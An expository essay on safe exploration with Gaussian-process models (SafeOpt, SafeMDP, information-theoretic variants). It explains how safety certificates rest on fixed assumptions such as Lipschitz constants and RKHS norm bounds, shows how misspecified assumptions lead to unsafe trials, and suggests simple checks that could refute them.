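# Can safe exploration test the model that certifies it as safe?

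## How a model decides where exploration may go

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learning system gather data through its own experiments without causing harm. It comes up in robotics, control engineering, medicine, and reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial which actions earn a reward. The methods rely on a *model*, which is the system's description of how the world responds to its choices, including how uncertain that description is. The system runs only the experiments that are safe according to the model, and the range of permitted experiments usually grows as data come in.

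In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) set out to tune the position controller of a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The controller had two adjustable numbers, called gains. One set how strongly the drone reacted to its distance from the target position, and the other set how strongly it reacted to its own speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and five seconds of flight gave a single performance score. The researchers had no model of the proprietary on-board controller or of the delays in the system, so they could not calculate the best gains and had to find them by flying. Some of the 10,000 pairs of gains they could choose from would certainly have crashed the drone.

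They reasoned that an unstable drone would score far worse than a stable one, so they set a minimum score and started from a pair of gains that was safe but performed poorly. After each flight, a program fitted a statistical model to all the scores so far and calculated which untried pairs would very probably stay above the minimum. The next flight could use only one of those pairs. After 30 flights, the program had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no pair it tried had scored below the minimum.

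Without that restriction, the search would have gone wrong at once. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, a standard method for such tuning problems, also fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one, but it may choose any pair. The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues considered would have started with the pair in one corner of the grid, where the model was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable. Such a choice is to be expected, because a trial far from all earlier ones tends to be the most informative. That distance also leaves no grounds for calling the trial safe.

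An error with a toy drone breaks a rotor, but in other applications it could injure a person. One application in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) is choosing stimulation patterns for electrodes implanted at the spinal cord, which help people recover after an injury. Some patterns might cause pain or harm, so a physician cannot try them all and keep the best. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should improve with experience but would almost certainly crash if it explored by taking random actions.

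### What has to be in place before the first trial

A system that must never make an unsafe trial cannot make any trial if it starts with no information. Sui and colleagues call the task hopeless without assumptions about the unknown function, and they make two kinds.

One requirement is an initial safe set, meaning at least one setting that is safe to begin with. In robotics, this is often easy to find. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, note that a simulation or an engineer's knowledge of the machine can often provide settings that are safe but perform badly. A rough physical model is enough for this, since most such models are accurate near the machine's normal operating point and less accurate further away.

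The other is an assumption of smoothness, and it does the harder work. To move beyond the initial set, the system has to infer from settings it has tried that some setting it has not tried is safe. In a discontinuous system that inference fails, because the slightest change of controller can lead to completely different behaviour. The simplest way to rule this out is a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper bound on how steeply a function can change. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

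$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$$

for every two inputs $x$ and $x'$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Suppose a tested setting scores 3 points above the threshold, and no score can change by more than 10 points per unit of distance. Then every setting within 0.3 units is safe too, though nobody has tried it. But if the true slope is 20 in places, a setting only 0.2 units away may already lie below the threshold, and the arithmetic will have declared it safe. An engineer who guesses far too high avoids this danger and gets a system that hardly dares to move.

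### The loop

A *certificate* is an argument, computed from the model and some assumptions, that a given state, action or setting is safe. The inference from tried to untried settings is one example. The *certified safe set* is everything the certificate currently permits. It may leave out some safe settings, and if an assumption is false, it may also include unsafe ones. A *safe probe* is an experiment that the system runs inside the certified safe set.

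*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop that a family of algorithms shares. The algorithm uses the current model to compute the certified safe set. Within that set, it identifies the settings that might be the best and those whose results might allow the set to expand. It tries whichever of these the model is most uncertain about and adds the result to the data. Then it updates the model and recomputes the certified safe set. SafeOpt, the algorithm by Sui and colleagues that the drone experiment built on, works this way.

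*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the same loop to the states of an environment a robot moves through, rather than to controller settings, and adds the condition that the robot must be able to reach a state safely and get back from it. Other methods keep the loop but change the certificate. Some use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose decrease at every step shows that a system is returning to its goal state. Others use a shield, a component that blocks any action it cannot prove safe.

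Even when everything works, exploration may not find every safe setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest set that exploration can reach from the safe seed by repeating the expansion step indefinitely. A region of safe settings on the far side of an unsafe strip can lie outside that set.

### Gaussian processes

The program that tuned the drone derived its certificate directly from a *Gaussian process* (GP), without using a Lipschitz constant. A GP is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function with a mean and an uncertainty at every input. It treats the function's values at any finite set of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. The *kernel*, a function $k(x,x')$, gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. With the usual kernels, this covariance falls off as the inputs move apart, over a distance called the *length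 scale*. Choosing a long length scale means assuming that the function changes slowly.

Suppose the system has made $n$ trials, at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and collected the noisy results in a vector $y_n$. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction for any input $x$ then has the following mean and variance:

$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top (K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_n$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top (K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(x)$$

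Here $k_n(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the inputs already tried, $K_n$ is the matrix of covariances among those inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean is a weighted sum of past results, and the trials that the kernel treats as most closely related to $x$ tend to get the most weight. The variance starts at its prior value $k(x,x)$, and each trial reduces it, with closer trials reducing it more. Together the two formulas describe the *posterior*, which is the model after it has been updated with the data.

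In a made-up example, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, the safety threshold is 0, and the only trial so far returned a score of 2. An untried neighbour has a covariance of 0.8 with the tried setting, so the formulas give it a mean of about 1.58 and a standard deviation of about 0.61. If the rule is that the mean minus two standard deviations must lie above the threshold, the neighbour passes, with a lower bound of about 0.37. If a shorter length scale reduces the covariance to 0.4, the mean drops to about 0.79, the standard deviation rises to about 0.92, and the lower bound falls to about −1.04, so the neighbour fails even though the data have not changed.

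The results $y_n$ do not appear in the second formula. As long as the kernel and the noise level stay fixed, the model's uncertainty therefore depends only on where the system has made its trials. A result that was very improbable under the model reduces the uncertainty exactly as much as one it predicted perfectly.

"Two standard deviations" is a rule of thumb. A proper guarantee needs a multiplier $\beta_n$ such that, with a stated probability, the true function lies within $\mu_n(x) \pm \beta_n\sigma_n(x)$ at every input and after every trial. The theorems that provide one rely on the *RKHS norm* (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space), which measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. Functions in this space are sums of kernel-shaped bumps, $f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$, or limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$.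 A gentle function needs only modest bumps, while one that varies faster than the kernel needs large bumps that partly cancel, so its norm is large. If the norm is at most $B$, then $B$ plus a term that depends on the noise and the trials is a valid multiplier. The width of the safety margin therefore depends directly on a guess about the unknown function's roughness, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that a bound on the norm is very hard to derive from the kind of knowledge engineers have.

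### What data change, and what they leave alone

In this loop, data update the posterior mean and variance, and therefore the certified safe set. They do not update the kernel, its length scale, the prior variance, the assumed noise level, the Lipschitz constant, the bound on the RKHS norm, or the belief that the initial settings are safe. These are the model's *fixed assumptions* during exploration. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues set both length scales to 0.05 by hand, the prior standard deviation to 5% of the starting controller's performance, and the noise to 10%.

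Ordinary Bayesian optimization often re-estimates the kernel's hyperparameters after each trial, but Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately kept them fixed in their 2016 paper. They explain that the system chooses its own data, and if it also fits the kernel to those data, nothing guarantees that the resulting intervals contain the true function, as the safety argument requires. They advise erring on the side of short length scales and large variances and accepting the extra trials this requires. The advice is sensible, but it protects the safety certificate by preventing the data from revising the assumptions behind it.

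Many other safe-exploration studies have also fixed these quantities. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) list several in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review of 110 papers with hardware experiments. They remark that it is not always clear how to determine the quantities when the function is truly unknown, and cite one group that traced safety violations to wrong values.

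A model is *well-calibrated* if its stated uncertainty contains the truth everywhere, either with certainty or with a stated probability. It is *misspecified* if its fixed assumptions are false, so that no amount of updating makes it true. The safety theorem in Berkenkamp and colleagues' work on Lyapunov functions explicitly assumes a well-calibrated model, one whose error, with high probability, stays within a multiple of its stated uncertainty for all states, all actions and any amount of data.

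### The question

Ideally, a safe probe would expose mistakes in the model as well as provide information about the world. But the probe is certified as safe using that same model. If the model is wrong, the certified safe set may be wrong too, and so may the judgement of which probes are informative. Two questions therefore apply to each method when one of its fixed assumptions is false. Could a probe inside the certified safe set reveal the error before another probe does harm? And does the method include a check that would detect the error from that probe's result?

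It is easy to answer yes too quickly, because "testing the model" can mean three different things.

It can mean reducing uncertainty within the model. The system takes the kernel and the other fixed assumptions for granted and narrows down which of the functions they allow is the real one. The loop is built for this, and when an algorithm selects its next probe, "informative" means likely to reduce this uncertainty. *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* compares several criteria for choosing measurements, and its abstract says that all of them "depend on the assumption that the hypothesis space is correct" and that this may be their main weakness.

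It can also mean *refuting* the model, that is, showing by observation that the model or one of its assumptions is false. In the made-up example with the covariance at 0.8, the model predicted a score of about 1.58 at the neighbouring setting. Suppose the system tries that setting and the score is 3.6. The trial was safe, but under the model a result that far from the prediction had only about a one in a thousand chance, so the kernel, the prior variance or the noise level is suspect. The update formulas only move the mean at that setting to about 3.55 and cut the standard deviation to 0.10, and the next round uses those values. The basic loop doesn't compare the prediction with the outcome, so somebody has to make that comparison before the surprise can be treated as evidence against the model.

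In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) argue that real data analysis does not work like an imaginary Bayesian agent that learns only by updating probabilities over a given set of hypotheses. In one of their own studies, they modelled how income affects voting in the American states. The model let each state lean towards either party but gave income the same effect everywhere, and updating could only find the best version of that model. They found the error by comparing graphs of the fitted curves with the survey responses. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that it was much larger in poor states than in rich ones. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed its check. Kruschke, a psychologist who commented on their paper, describes this kind of check as the analyst's way out of the set of models assumed at the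 start.

The third sense of testing the model is confirming it, which is harder. On the falsificationist view of science, to which Gelman and Shalizi are sympathetic, tests can reject a hypothesis but never establish it in the same way. Safe exploration adds another difficulty, because all its data come from inside the certified safe set, while the smoothness assumption is used to justify the next step outside it. Two probes refute a Lipschitz constant if their scores differ by more than it allows, after a margin for noise, but even a thousand probes consistent with the constant don't rule out a sharp drop just beyond the last one.

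## SafeOpt: enlarging a safe set with a Gaussian process

SafeOpt looks for the best setting in a finite list $D$ while trying only safe ones. A setting $x$ counts as safe if $f(x)\ge h$, where $f$ is unknown and the user chooses the threshold $h$. The user also supplies a GP prior, a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a seed set $S_0$ of settings known to be safe. Sui and colleagues therefore rely on two separate smoothness assumptions. The prior's kernel determines how much the algorithm can infer from noisy measurements, and $L$ limits how far it may move beyond the settings already certified.

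### One round of the algorithm

At the start of round $t$, the algorithm uses the GP posterior to compute a confidence interval for every setting:

$$Q_t(x)=\left[\mu_{t-1}(x)-\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\ \ \mu_{t-1}(x)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\right]$$

Here the multiplier is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, so $\beta_t$ is the square of the multiplier $\beta_n$ introduced above. The algorithm then intersects the interval with all earlier intervals for the same setting, $C_t(x)=C_{t-1}(x)\cap Q_t(x)$. A seed starts with $C_0(x)=[h,\infty)$ because the user has vouched for it, and every other setting starts with the whole number line. The interval $C_t(x)$ has lower end $\ell_t(x)$, upper end $u_t(x)$ and width $w_t(x)$.

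The lower ends determine the certified safe set:

$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\{x'\in D:\ \ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\}$$

This is the Lipschitz inference from the previous section, with the lower end $\ell_t(x)$ in place of an exact score. A new setting $x'$ can be certified from a single setting that is already certified.

Within $S_t$, the algorithm considers two kinds of setting. *Expanders* could enlarge the safe set. To find them, the algorithm repeats the safety calculation with the upper end $u_t(x)$ in place of the lower one and checks whether any uncertified setting would pass. *Maximizers* could be the best certified setting, because their upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in $S_t$. With $h=0$ and $L=1$, a setting with the interval $[0.5, 2]$ certifies every setting within a distance of 0.5, and it is an expander if an uncertified setting lies within a distance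 of 2. The algorithm tries the expander or maximizer with the widest interval.

The expanders matter because SafeOpt may have to try mediocre settings before it can certify better ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. That rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped settings at the edge of the safe set that scored just above the threshold, even when better settings lay beyond them.

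### Where the norm bound enters

The safety of all this depends on the intervals containing the true function. For that, Sui and colleagues use

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t\,\log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $B$ is an upper bound on the squared RKHS norm of $f$, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the user will accept. $\gamma_t$ is the most information that any $t$ measurements could provide about a function drawn from the GP. The formula comes from *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009), which studies optimization without a safety constraint.

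It is easiest to see why a norm belongs in the formula when measurements are exact. In the function space that belongs to a kernel, the value of $f$ at $x$ equals an inner product, $f(x)=\langle f, k(x,\cdot)\rangle$. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, $\mu_n(x)=\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$, so the prediction error is an inner product too:

$$|f(x)-\mu_n(x)|=\Big|\Big\langle f,\ k(x,\cdot)-\sum_i w_i\,k(x_i,\cdot)\Big\rangle\Big|\ \le\ \|f\|_k\,\sigma_n(x)$$

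The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since the norm of the second factor is $\sigma_n(x)$. A function with norm 3 can therefore differ from the prediction by up to three standard deviations. A user who believes its norm is 1 gets intervals a third as wide as the worst case requires, and cannot detect the error from the calculation.

The rest of the formula allows for noise, and its constants are very large. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the noise term alone makes the multiplier about 136 in the first round, and the multiplier grows in later rounds. Even at a setting the system has just tried, where the standard deviation has dropped to 0.1, the lower bound would lie more than 13 points below the measured score, so the algorithm would hardly ever leave its seed set.

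Later work found tighter bounds. The one that Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most common in analyses of SafeOpt gives the multiplier itself as

$$\|f\|_k+R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\log(1/\delta)\right)}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise. The user still has to guess the norm. In practice, programmers have avoided the guess by setting the multiplier to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This voids the guarantee, and in tests by Fiedler and colleagues it led to unsafe trials.

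### The guarantee and what it calls reachable

By the safety theorem, the probability that every setting SafeOpt tries satisfies $f(x_t)\ge h$ is at least $1-\delta$. The theorem requires $f$ to be $L$-Lipschitz, with a squared norm under the chosen kernel of at most $B$. The noise must have mean zero given everything that has happened before, and its magnitude must never exceed a known bound. There must be at least one seed, all seeds must be safe, and $\beta_t$ must follow the formula.

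Under the same conditions, SafeOpt also finds a good setting. After enough rounds, the certified setting with the highest lower bound scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best setting that is *safely reachable*. Sufficiently many means $t^*$ rounds, the smallest whole number for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{C_1\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C_1$ depends only on the noise level and $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements.

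To define reachability, Sui and colleagues imagine that the system has learned $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere in a set $S$. It could then add every setting that the Lipschitz rule certifies:

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{x\in D:\ \text{some } x'\in S \text{ has } f(x')-\varepsilon-L\,d(x',x)\ge h\}$$

It could learn $f$ on this larger set, apply the rule again, and continue until nothing new passed. The result, $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$, is the safely reachable set. An algorithm that relies only on $L$ and can learn $f$ only to within $\varepsilon$ will never certify anything outside this set, so the theorem doesn't guarantee finding the best setting overall. The definition uses the true $f$ but the assumed Lipschitz constant, so if the constant is too low, the safely reachable set can include unsafe settings.

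Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions drawn from a GP that matched its prior, so its assumptions held. They then tested it on film recommendations, where an unsafe trial meant suggesting a film that the user had rated below the average of all ratings. For one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions were safe, while the fourth suggestion from an algorithm without the safety constraint was a film the user disliked. Across all users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe suggestions. They also ran a test using recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries.

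In both applications, the prior came from data that SafeOpt had not collected. For the films, the researchers derived it from other users' ratings, and for the rats, they fitted the kernel to 351 recorded stimulations. This is a sensible way to choose a kernel when such data exist, but a system exploring a new machine may have none. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating a Lipschitz constant requires measurements, which must already be safe.

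### Surprising results do not widen the intervals

As the posterior formulas showed, a GP's uncertainty depends on where the system has measured, not on the results. Srinivas and colleagues remark that a rule that always measures at the point of greatest uncertainty "does not even depend on observations", so one could list all its measurements in advance. SafeOpt's choices do depend on the results, because these affect which settings it certifies and therefore which it can try. But for any given set of trials, the width of $Q_t(x)$ is fixed at $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. Intersecting the interval with earlier ones can narrow it but not widen it.

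Extending the earlier made-up example shows what this can lead to. In that example, the first setting scored 2, and its neighbour scored 3.6 where the model had predicted 1.58. The extended version adds a third and a fourth setting at the same spacing and uses the common squared exponential kernel, with covariance 0.8 at one step, 0.41 at two and 0.13 at three. As before, a setting passes if its mean minus two standard deviations is above 0.

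| | Neighbour scores 1.58, as predicted | Neighbour scores 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Third setting: mean and standard deviation | 0.81 and 0.48 | 3.36 and 0.48 |
| Third setting: lower bound | −0.15 | 2.39 |
| Fourth setting: mean and standard deviation | 0.27 and 0.86 | 1.89 and 0.86 |
| Fourth setting: lower bound | −1.45 | 0.17 |

Neither of the two further settings passes if the prediction comes true, but both pass if it fails badly. A jump from 2 to 3.6 suggests that the function varies faster than the kernel assumes, which is a reason to extrapolate less. The model instead continues the upward trend and certifies both untried settings.

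SafeOpt could treat an empty intersection of confidence intervals as a warning. The neighbour's interval ran from 0.37 to 2.79 before the trial and runs from 3.35 to 3.74 after it. The two don't overlap, so their intersection $C_t(x)$ is empty. If the theorem's conditions hold and the multiplier follows the formula, an empty intersection has a probability of at most $\delta$, so finding one would be strong evidence that a condition is false. But the published algorithm has no instruction for this case and goes on to use the lower end of $C_t(x)$, which is undefined when $C_t(x)$ is empty.

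As long as the intersections are not empty, they also keep the lower bounds from falling, so the certified safe set never shrinks. This is harmless if the assumptions are true, because every earlier certificate was correct. But if the assumptions are false, SafeOpt may still try a certified setting even after a worrying result next to it.

### A function that falls faster than assumed

The Lipschitz rule has the same weakness, which is easy to see when measurements are exact. Suppose settings $x$ run from 0 upwards, a setting is safe if $f(x)\ge 0$, and the assumed Lipschitz constant is 1. The true $f$ equals 1 up to $x=1.2$, then falls with slope $-3$ and crosses zero at about 1.53.

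The system measures at 0 and gets 1, which certifies everything up to $x=1$. It measures at 1 and gets 1 again, which certifies everything up to $x=2$. Both measurements are consistent with the assumed constant. If the system then tries $x=2$, it finds $f=-1.4$. This drop of 2.4 over a distance of 1 refutes the assumption, but there was no evidence against it before the accident. SafeOpt's selection rule favors this step because the GP is most uncertain at the certified setting furthest from the data.

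Suppose the system instead moves on from 1 in steps of 0.25. At 1.25 it measures 0.85, a drop of 0.15, which is within the 0.25 that the assumption allows. At 1.5 it measures 0.1, a further drop of 0.75 over a distance of 0.25, which is three times as steep as the assumption allows. The system has refuted its own safety assumption while staying, narrowly, within the truly safe region.

That helps only if the system acts on the refutation, and SafeOpt would not. The value of 0.85 at 1.25 certifies every setting up to 2.1, and the bad result at 1.5 does not change that, because SafeOpt needs only one certified setting to certify another. The next step of 0.25 leads to 1.75, where $f=-0.65$. On these assumptions the "safely reachable" set extends even further, to 2.2.

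Checking $L$ would take very little computation. After each trial, the system could compute the slope between every pair of measurements and stop if any slope exceeded $L$. If the noise never exceeds a bound $\sigma_0$, the system would first subtract $2\sigma_0$ from the difference between each pair of measured values.

Other conditions of the theorem allow similar checks. Two results at the same setting that differ by more than $2\sigma_0$ refute the noise bound. The norm bound can also be refuted, because with exact measurements $y$ and kernel matrix $K$, the squared norm of $f$ is at least $y^\top K^{-1}y$. If the scores of 2 and 3.6 in the earlier example had been exact, the squared norm would be at least 15.1, whereas a second score in line with the prediction would have required only 4. A user who had set $B=10$ could therefore have found that the bound was wrong by doing this calculation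 after two safe trials. SafeOpt includes none of these checks.

### Places the system must be able to leave

A robot exploring terrain can't jump from place to place as a tuning program jumps between settings, and it may enter a place that is safe in itself but has no safe way out. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, guards against this. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an environment as a set of states and the actions that lead between them.)

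SafeMDP first applies the Lipschitz rule to find states where an unknown safety feature is above the threshold. It keeps only those that the robot can reach in one step from the previous safe set and from which it can return to that set, in any number of steps, through states that pass the rule. Among the remaining states that might expand the safe set, SafeMDP selects the most uncertain one and sends the robot there by the shortest safe path. It uses SafeOpt's formula for $\beta_t$. The theorem covers every state along the path, with the extra condition that the robot can travel between any two seed states without leaving the seed set.

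The researchers simulated a rover on a digital map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at a more cautious 25 degrees. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe slope. A version that did not check whether the rover could return safely soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.

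The return requirement protects the robot from one kind of mistake, but the certificate for the way back depends on a fixed assumption. SafeMDP treats the result of every action as known and deterministic, so a robot that drives north always arrives in the next square to the north. A rover that slipped sideways on sand would immediately have evidence against this assumption, and such evidence would be plentiful because the robot usually makes many more moves than measurements. But the algorithm updates only its model of the safety feature and never compares where the robot arrived with where it should have arrived.

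Exploration doesn't test the kernel either. The researchers write that they had to tune its hyperparameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, and they chose a length scale of 14.5 metres. They also fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, which is less cautious than the theorem requires. A bad choice in simulation means one failed run, but for a rover on Mars these values would have to be right before it set off.

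### Choosing probes for the information they give

SafeOpt uses the Lipschitz constant both to certify settings and to find expanders, and the constant's value affects how well the algorithm explores. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, showed this with $f(x)=e^{-x}+0.05$, which is always safe but approaches the threshold of 0 as $x$ increases. They certified settings directly from the GP and used the constant only to find expanders. When the constant was too low, almost every setting counted as an expander, and the algorithm wasted trials far from the threshold. When it was too high, no setting near the threshold counted as an expander, and exploration could stall.

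Their alternative does without the constant. It asks how much a trial at a certified setting $x$ would reveal about whether some other setting $z$ is safe. Let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if $z$ is safe and 0 if not. The entropy $H_n[\Psi(z)]$ measures the model's uncertainty about this after $n$ trials, and it is greatest when the model gives even odds. The value of a trial is the expected drop in entropy:

$$I_n(x;z)=H_n[\Psi(z)]-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H_{n+1}[\Psi(z)\mid x,y]\big]$$

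The algorithm tries the certified $x$ that makes this largest under the best choice of $z$. A trial close to $z$ is usually more informative than a distant one, and a trial right beside an old measurement adds little information. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (final version 2026) combines this criterion with a second one that measures information about the best value, and proves that the combined algorithm finds the safely reachable optimum.

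A method that looks for informative experiments is a weaker test of the model than it seems, because the expectation in the formula is taken over the model's own predictions. A result to which the model assigns almost no probability adds almost nothing to the expected value of a trial, even if it would refute the kernel. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* also proves that the information about safety from a trial at $x$ is at most $\ln 2\cdot\sigma_n^2(x)/\sigma_\nu^2$, where $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the noise variance. So the criterion gives a low value to trials where the model is confident, whether or not the confidence is justified.

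The guarantee has the same limit. Without a Lipschitz constant, the paper defines the reachable set as whatever every "well behaved" GP would eventually certify, meaning every GP whose intervals always contain the true function. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that safety depends on the kernel and the norm bound. The later version also makes the certified safe set harder to correct. In the 2022 version, a setting other than the seed loses its certificate if new data push its lower bound below the threshold, whereas the later version keeps every previously certified setting.

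Neither SafeMDP nor the information criterion is designed to test its fixed assumptions, and both would often give a low rank to a trial that was. In the slope example, the expected information gain from a trial at 1.25 is small because the system has just measured at 1. That nearby measurement also makes the model's prediction at 1.25 precise, and precise predictions are the easiest to prove wrong. At $x=2$ the interval is wide, so a much larger deviation from the prediction would still fit the model, and by then the system may have crossed into the unsafe region.

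## SafeOpt run on false assumptions, and a version that needs fewer

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the theorem's multiplier with a constant, often 2. To test whether this does any harm, they ran SafeOpt on functions they had generated themselves, so they knew the true norm, the steepest slope and the truly safe region, none of which an engineer with a new machine would know.

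### The customary multiplier

They first tested the confidence intervals without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, all with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 measurements at random inputs and normally distributed noise of variance 0.01. They fitted a GP to every data set, using the correct kernel, length scale and noise variance. Then they checked on a fine grid whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the predicted mean.

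On average, 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets failed this check. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 for counts between 0 and 10,000 with that average. This means that the intervals nearly always held for many functions and nearly always failed for others. An engineer has only one function and can't tell in advance which kind it is. The failures are consistent with the mathematics, since a function of norm 10 can lie up to ten standard deviations from the prediction even when the measurements are exact.

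A confidence interval can fail to contain the function without leading to an unsafe trial, so Fiedler and colleagues next ran SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2. They set each function's safety threshold at its mean minus 0.2 standard deviations, so that every function had safe and unsafe regions. The Lipschitz constant was 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. The kernel, the noise variance and the seeds were also correct.

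On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 SafeOpt runs included an unsafe trial. The researchers had picked that function because it produced many violations, and the average over all 100 functions was 3.95%. They defend the choice by arguing that safety has to hold for every possible function, which is fair when testing a guarantee. The average is a better estimate of how often SafeOpt fails in practice, though it too depends on how the researchers generated their functions.

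### The valid formula with a right and a wrong norm

The original formula for the multiplier is far too cautious to use, so Fiedler and colleagues replaced it with a tighter one that follows from earlier work on linear bandits:

$$\beta_t=\|f\|_k+\frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}K_t\right)\right)}$$

Here $R$ is a bound on the size of the noise, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, and $K_t$ is the matrix of covariances among the inputs tried so far. A computer can evaluate the determinant directly, but $\gamma_t$ in the older formulas can be hard to compute. With a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the noise term is about 3.9 after one trial, whereas the original formula gave about 136.

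They ran SafeOpt with this formula, a permitted failure probability of 1% and the true norm of 10, and there were no unsafe trials. They then gave SafeOpt a false norm of 2.5 and changed nothing else. On the function where SafeOpt had done so badly before, 1,338 of 10,000 runs now included an unsafe trial. The table gives the results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. The last row is for LoSBO, the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. Final performance is the function's value at the setting the algorithm would recommend at the end, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

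| Version | Exploration never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
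| LoSBO, multiplier 2 | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% for each function separately. With the norm set too low, the rate on the worst function was more than thirteen times that, even though the average across functions was only 0.859%. Somebody who tested a guessed norm on benchmark functions and looked only at the average could easily conclude that the guess was fine.

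Data from safe trials can sometimes refute a norm bound, as the earlier calculation with scores of 2 and 3.6 showed. Fiedler and colleagues did not include such a check, so nobody knows how many of the 1,338 bad runs it would have flagged before the first unsafe trial.

### Why a larger guess does not solve the problem

Assuming a very large norm, as an engineer who is unsure of the true value might, can prevent exploration from starting. In the table, exploration never started in 30% of runs even with the correct norm, and doubling the norm raised this to 68%.

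This is because SafeOpt can certify a new setting only if the lower bound at some certified setting is above the threshold. With the prior and noise from the example above, an assumed norm of 10 gives a multiplier of about 13.9 after one trial at a single seed, where the standard deviation has dropped to about 0.1. The seed must then score about 1.4 above the threshold before SafeOpt can certify even its closest neighbours. If the assumed norm is 20, the seed must score about 2.4 above. Seeds are usually safe but mediocre, and from such a seed SafeOpt may never certify any other setting.

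It is also hard to say what "very large" would mean. Mathematicians understand the RKHS norm well and can write it in several ways, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which anyone has turned engineering knowledge into a number for it. One way of writing it applies to kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs:

$$\|f\|_k^2\ \propto\ \int\frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)}\,d\omega$$

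Here $\hat f(\omega)$ is the strength of the component of $f$ with frequency $\omega$, and $\hat k(\omega)$ is the same for the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, $\hat k(\omega)$ falls extremely fast as the frequency rises, so fine ripples make the norm large. If a ripple of fixed height spans many wavelengths, halving its wavelength from two length scales to one doubles its steepest slope but multiplies its norm by about 1,600.

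An engineer may well know a limit on how steep a performance function is, for example that a small change to a controller gain can't change the tracking error by more than a few centimetres. Hardly anyone knows how strong the function's ripples are at each frequency, and a ripple far too small to measure can still make the norm enormous.

For the same reason, measurements can provide only lower bounds on the norm, like the one calculated earlier from two scores, so a guess consistent with every measurement could still be too low. Other researchers nevertheless try to estimate the norm from data, as in *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025).

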